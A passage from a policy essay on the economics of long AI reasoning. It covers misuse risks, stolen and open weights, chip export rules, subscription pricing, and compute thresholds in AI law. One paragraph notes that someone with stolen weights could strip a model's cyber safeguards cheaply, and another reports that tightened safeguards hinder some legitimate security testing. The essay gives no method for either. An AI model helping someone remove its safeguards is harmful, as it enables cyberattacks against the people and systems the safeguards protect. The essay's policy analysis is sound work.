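High inference costs are less of an obstacle for someone with only a few tasks. If a task costs $20 with long reasoning, a hundred tasks cost $2,000, whether the developer spent a million dollars on the model or five billion. These costs therefore offer little protection against misuse by such a person, and Ord thinks long reasoning could even increase the danger. When it can make up for a model's weakness, more models become good enough for a few harmful tasks, such as helping someone obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

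Recent hacking tests show that the cost can be low. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would pay an engineer for 84 minutes at $120 an hour. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers can't simply buy this performance. But someone with stolen weights could try to remove the safeguards, and a cost of $168 per run would not deter them.

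The thief would also need suitable chips, but only briefly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that puts the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip at $7.19 an hour in late November. Eight of them can hold in memory a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, and would cost about $1,400 a day to rent.

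Most people who want a leading model's help can buy it from the developer, so stealing the weights would save them little. The weights are worth most to people the developer would refuse to serve.

### Free weights and the cost of using them

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no one needs to steal them. Ord argues that heavy inference makes these models both less useful and less worrying, because users still have to pay to run them. As with stolen weights, the exception is someone with only a few tasks, who has little inference to pay for.

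Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December.

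Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on the cost of checking the work. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus 5.5 and 10 cents with Ergo, and the user can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Cost per success, Opus 5.5 | Cost per success, Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.18 | $0.15 |
| $1 | $2.35 | $1.69 |
| $5 | $7.06 | $7.85 |

Ergo is much cheaper when software can check the result for free. Once a check costs more than about $2.80, the stronger model is cheaper because the user has fewer failures to check. An employer who pays an engineer to review each attempt would usually spend well over that on each check.

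A developer that publishes a model's weights can't refuse a user's requests or watch for misuse, so any limits have to be built into the model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above its predecessor's 33%.

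### Chips in many places

A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, because they must keep combining their updates to the model's parameters. Inference is easier to divide up. One copy of a large model may need a rack of chips, but two customers' tasks are independent, so a company can run them in different buildings or countries.

Ord expects this to ease the shortage of electrical power, since companies would no longer need so much of it in one place. This would also make oversight harder, because a government that watches only the largest data centres could miss a great deal of inference elsewhere. With more companies able to supply the computing, it would be harder to enforce chip export controls and rules that require suppliers to know their customers.

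The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies had been renting such chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that oversees exports, issued a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

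"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, those chips could supply about 4,600 worker-equivalents, but only 46 if every task needed 100 times as many tokens. A fixed limit on chips therefore restricts AI labour much more tightly when the work needs long reasoning.

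The limit may also be easier to get around for inference than for training. The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A company would need such links to train a large model, but not to run thousands of unrelated tasks. Officials might therefore have trouble telling whether several small, separate contracts serve the same customer.

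The same rule formally removed an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. US policy thus moved in the direction Ord's argument suggests, toward less control over weights and more over the chips that run them. This was probably a coincidence, since the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden rule and would replace it.

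### What Chinese developers expect

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

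Besides the problem with chips, OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping competitors from using their models' answers for distillation, which has already delayed GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from the US government and American AI companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag competitors by up to nine months.

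A nine-month lag would reduce the number of AI workers as well as their ability. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given ability about threefold each year. If a Chinese company were nine months behind in these algorithms, it would need about 2.3 times as much computation for each task as the leaders (3^0.75 ≈ 2.3), so the same chips would supply fewer than half as many workers.

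Developers that are short of chips can make models that need less computation. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, in late November, and says a new design lets the model match those with two to three trillion. Publishing the weights also helps, because customers can then run the model on their own chips.

### What more money buys

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president, Liz Taylor and a man on the street corner all drink the same Coke. AI was briefly similar, in that most customers got much the same service. Ord thinks that period ended when OpenAI began to charge ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference.

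A larger pre-trained model usually improves every customer's answers, whereas longer reasoning improves only the answers that somebody pays for. OpenAI's prices have since spread further apart. The table combines OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits* with a list of plans from Lindy, which sells AI software. Work and Codex are OpenAI's services for longer tasks and programming, and GPT-6 Pro is a chat service running on GPT-6 Astra.

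| Plan in autumn 2026 | Monthly price | Strongest options | Change to Work and Codex allowance on 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Smaller models | – |
| Go | $8 | Smaller models | – |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex | None |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Pro | Doubled |
| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Pro | Planned cut cancelled out |
| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Pro and the fastest service | Doubled |

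The most expensive plan now costs 25 times as much as Plus, compared with ten times when Ord made his point. But people who pay $20 can use Astra too, and much of the extra money buys more or faster use of the same model. Companies can also get GPT-6 Pro through a Business plan, which costs $20 to $25 per user a month with a minimum of two users, so using the strongest options doesn't require spending hundreds of dollars.

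The last column of the table results from a shortage. OpenAI stopped selling new $200 plans on 10 September because demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high. When sales resumed on 30 September, the plan included about half as much use as before, according to *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI said cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour limit should make up for the cut.

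When OpenAI launched the $500 plan, Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported that existing subscribers would lose half their allowance on 30 October. After they objected, OpenAI instead doubled the limits on that date (McNeal (2026), *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). OpenAI left the Plus allowance unchanged, so the gap between the $20 and $100 plans doubled. A subscriber's access to long reasoning can therefore change by a factor of two within weeks, even if the price and the model stay the same.

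Customers who need more can pay per token through the API, the service that connects OpenAI's models to other software. The next table comes from ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Price per million tokens | New text read | Cached text reread | Text written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

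OpenAI says a higher reasoning effort doesn't change a model's price per token but can change the number of tokens and so the total cost. If Astra writes 10 million tokens to solve a difficult problem, the bill is $400. A Plus subscriber's monthly $20 would buy a twentieth of those tokens. A subscription may include more use than its price would buy through the API, but no ordinary subscriber can match OpenAI's staff. The median researcher there uses inference worth more in a day than the $500 plan costs in a month.

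### A gap in time

The main reply to Ord is that people with less money get the same ability a little later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, something that costs 25 times what a person can afford, the ratio between OpenAI's $500 and $20 plans, becomes affordable in 15 months. Ord accepts that costs will fall. He told 80,000 Hours that human-level AI would then enter society as fast as it became cheaper, instead of all at once when a training run ended.

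For a lot of work, getting access a year late is a small disadvantage. A student who gets last year's best mathematics tutor for $20 is hardly worse off because someone else has a better one, and an accountant can balance the same books with an older model.

The delay matters more when people compete. If a law firm can afford the longest reasoning and its opponent can't, the opponent will get the same help a year later, but by then the case may be over and the richer firm will have something better. Falling prices shorten each delay, but new abilities keep appearing at high prices, so the delays recur.

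Falling prices also help people with bad intentions. In AISI's hacking test, the median cost of a successful run was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later. A high price may keep a dangerous ability away from most people for a few months, but after that, developers and governments have to restrict access in other ways.

### Who gets permission

Developers restricted access to several of their strongest models in 2026. In May, Anthropic was still withholding Claude Mythos from general release because it considered the model too powerful, while AISI tested successive versions (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic and Google were offering the most cyber-capable versions of their current models only through separate access programmes, according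 to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

Two customers can also pay the same price and get different answers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. When the company lowered Astra's API price in November, it also tightened the model's cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the new safeguards may interfere with some legitimate security testing. A small security company might therefore now be able to afford the model but be unable to use it for its main work.

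A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing system. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now need something close to a licence in practice.

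Developers can usually use a model while outsiders wait for its release. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 November, a week before the public could use it, so OpenAI must have had a working model by then. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every three months. At that pace, customers' models have a horizon about a fifth shorter than the developer's if they are 30 days behind, and three-quarters shorter if they are six months behind.

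Long reasoning can widen the gap between the models a developer can use and those the public can use, if the developer keeps a costly model in-house until it has distilled a cheaper version. Ord worries that public opinion and policy would then have less time to adjust, because people outside the company couldn't try the strongest systems. He suggests this strengthens the case for regulating AI companies as a whole, not only the models they release.

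### Laws that count training compute

Many AI laws apply extra requirements only to models whose training took more than a certain amount of computation. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. An order by President Biden that is no longer in force set it at 10²⁶, as does California's SB 53, which also considers the company's revenue. These thresholds spare most developers from rules meant for the strongest models, and they worked reasonably well when more training was the main way to make a model stronger.

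Long reasoning makes training compute a weaker guide to a model's ability. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, well above both thresholds.

This assumes that 10,000 times more inference can replace 1,000 times more training. At the low end of Ord's range, that much inference would replace only 100 times more training. The model would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, still ten times the EU's threshold.

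Multiplying inference by 10,000 can be practical for a few tasks because it adds little to the computation already used for training. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters. A task that normally takes 10,000 tokens would take 100 million, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP without counting attention. A thousand such tasks would use about 2% as much computation as training the model did. The user could run about 55 million of them before using as much computation as it takes to train the 10²⁷ model.

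The weak point in Ord's example is that many models stop improving long before they use 10,000 times their usual inference. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But those are two different models, so this does not show that one small model could improve over the whole range.

A less extreme case has already occurred. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

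Even so, Ord does not conclude that governments should give up the thresholds. The largest models also improve when they reason for longer, so the strongest systems will probably still be above the threshold. A threshold can therefore still identify the leading models, but it misses smaller ones that reach last year's level by reasoning at length, and that level may be enough for someone planning a few harmful tasks.

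Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to reason at length. Ord warns that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. Regulators could also test models with a large inference budget and apply the stricter rules to any that perform above a certain level.

The EU has adopted part of this approach. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details the AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models, developers should take inference compute into account. Caparelli Piochi would make this more specific by having developers declare the longest reasoning they will allow and test for dangerous abilities at that length. This works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. If the weights are public, each user decides how long the model reasons, and a test at the developer's chosen limit may not show what the model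 can do with longer reasoning.

The code also leaves out most models below the threshold, because it covers only the most advanced ones. The Act lets the EU's AI Office fix this for a particular model by designating it a systemic risk because of its abilities. According to Ord, SB 53 would not let California make a similar switch from training compute to measured ability.
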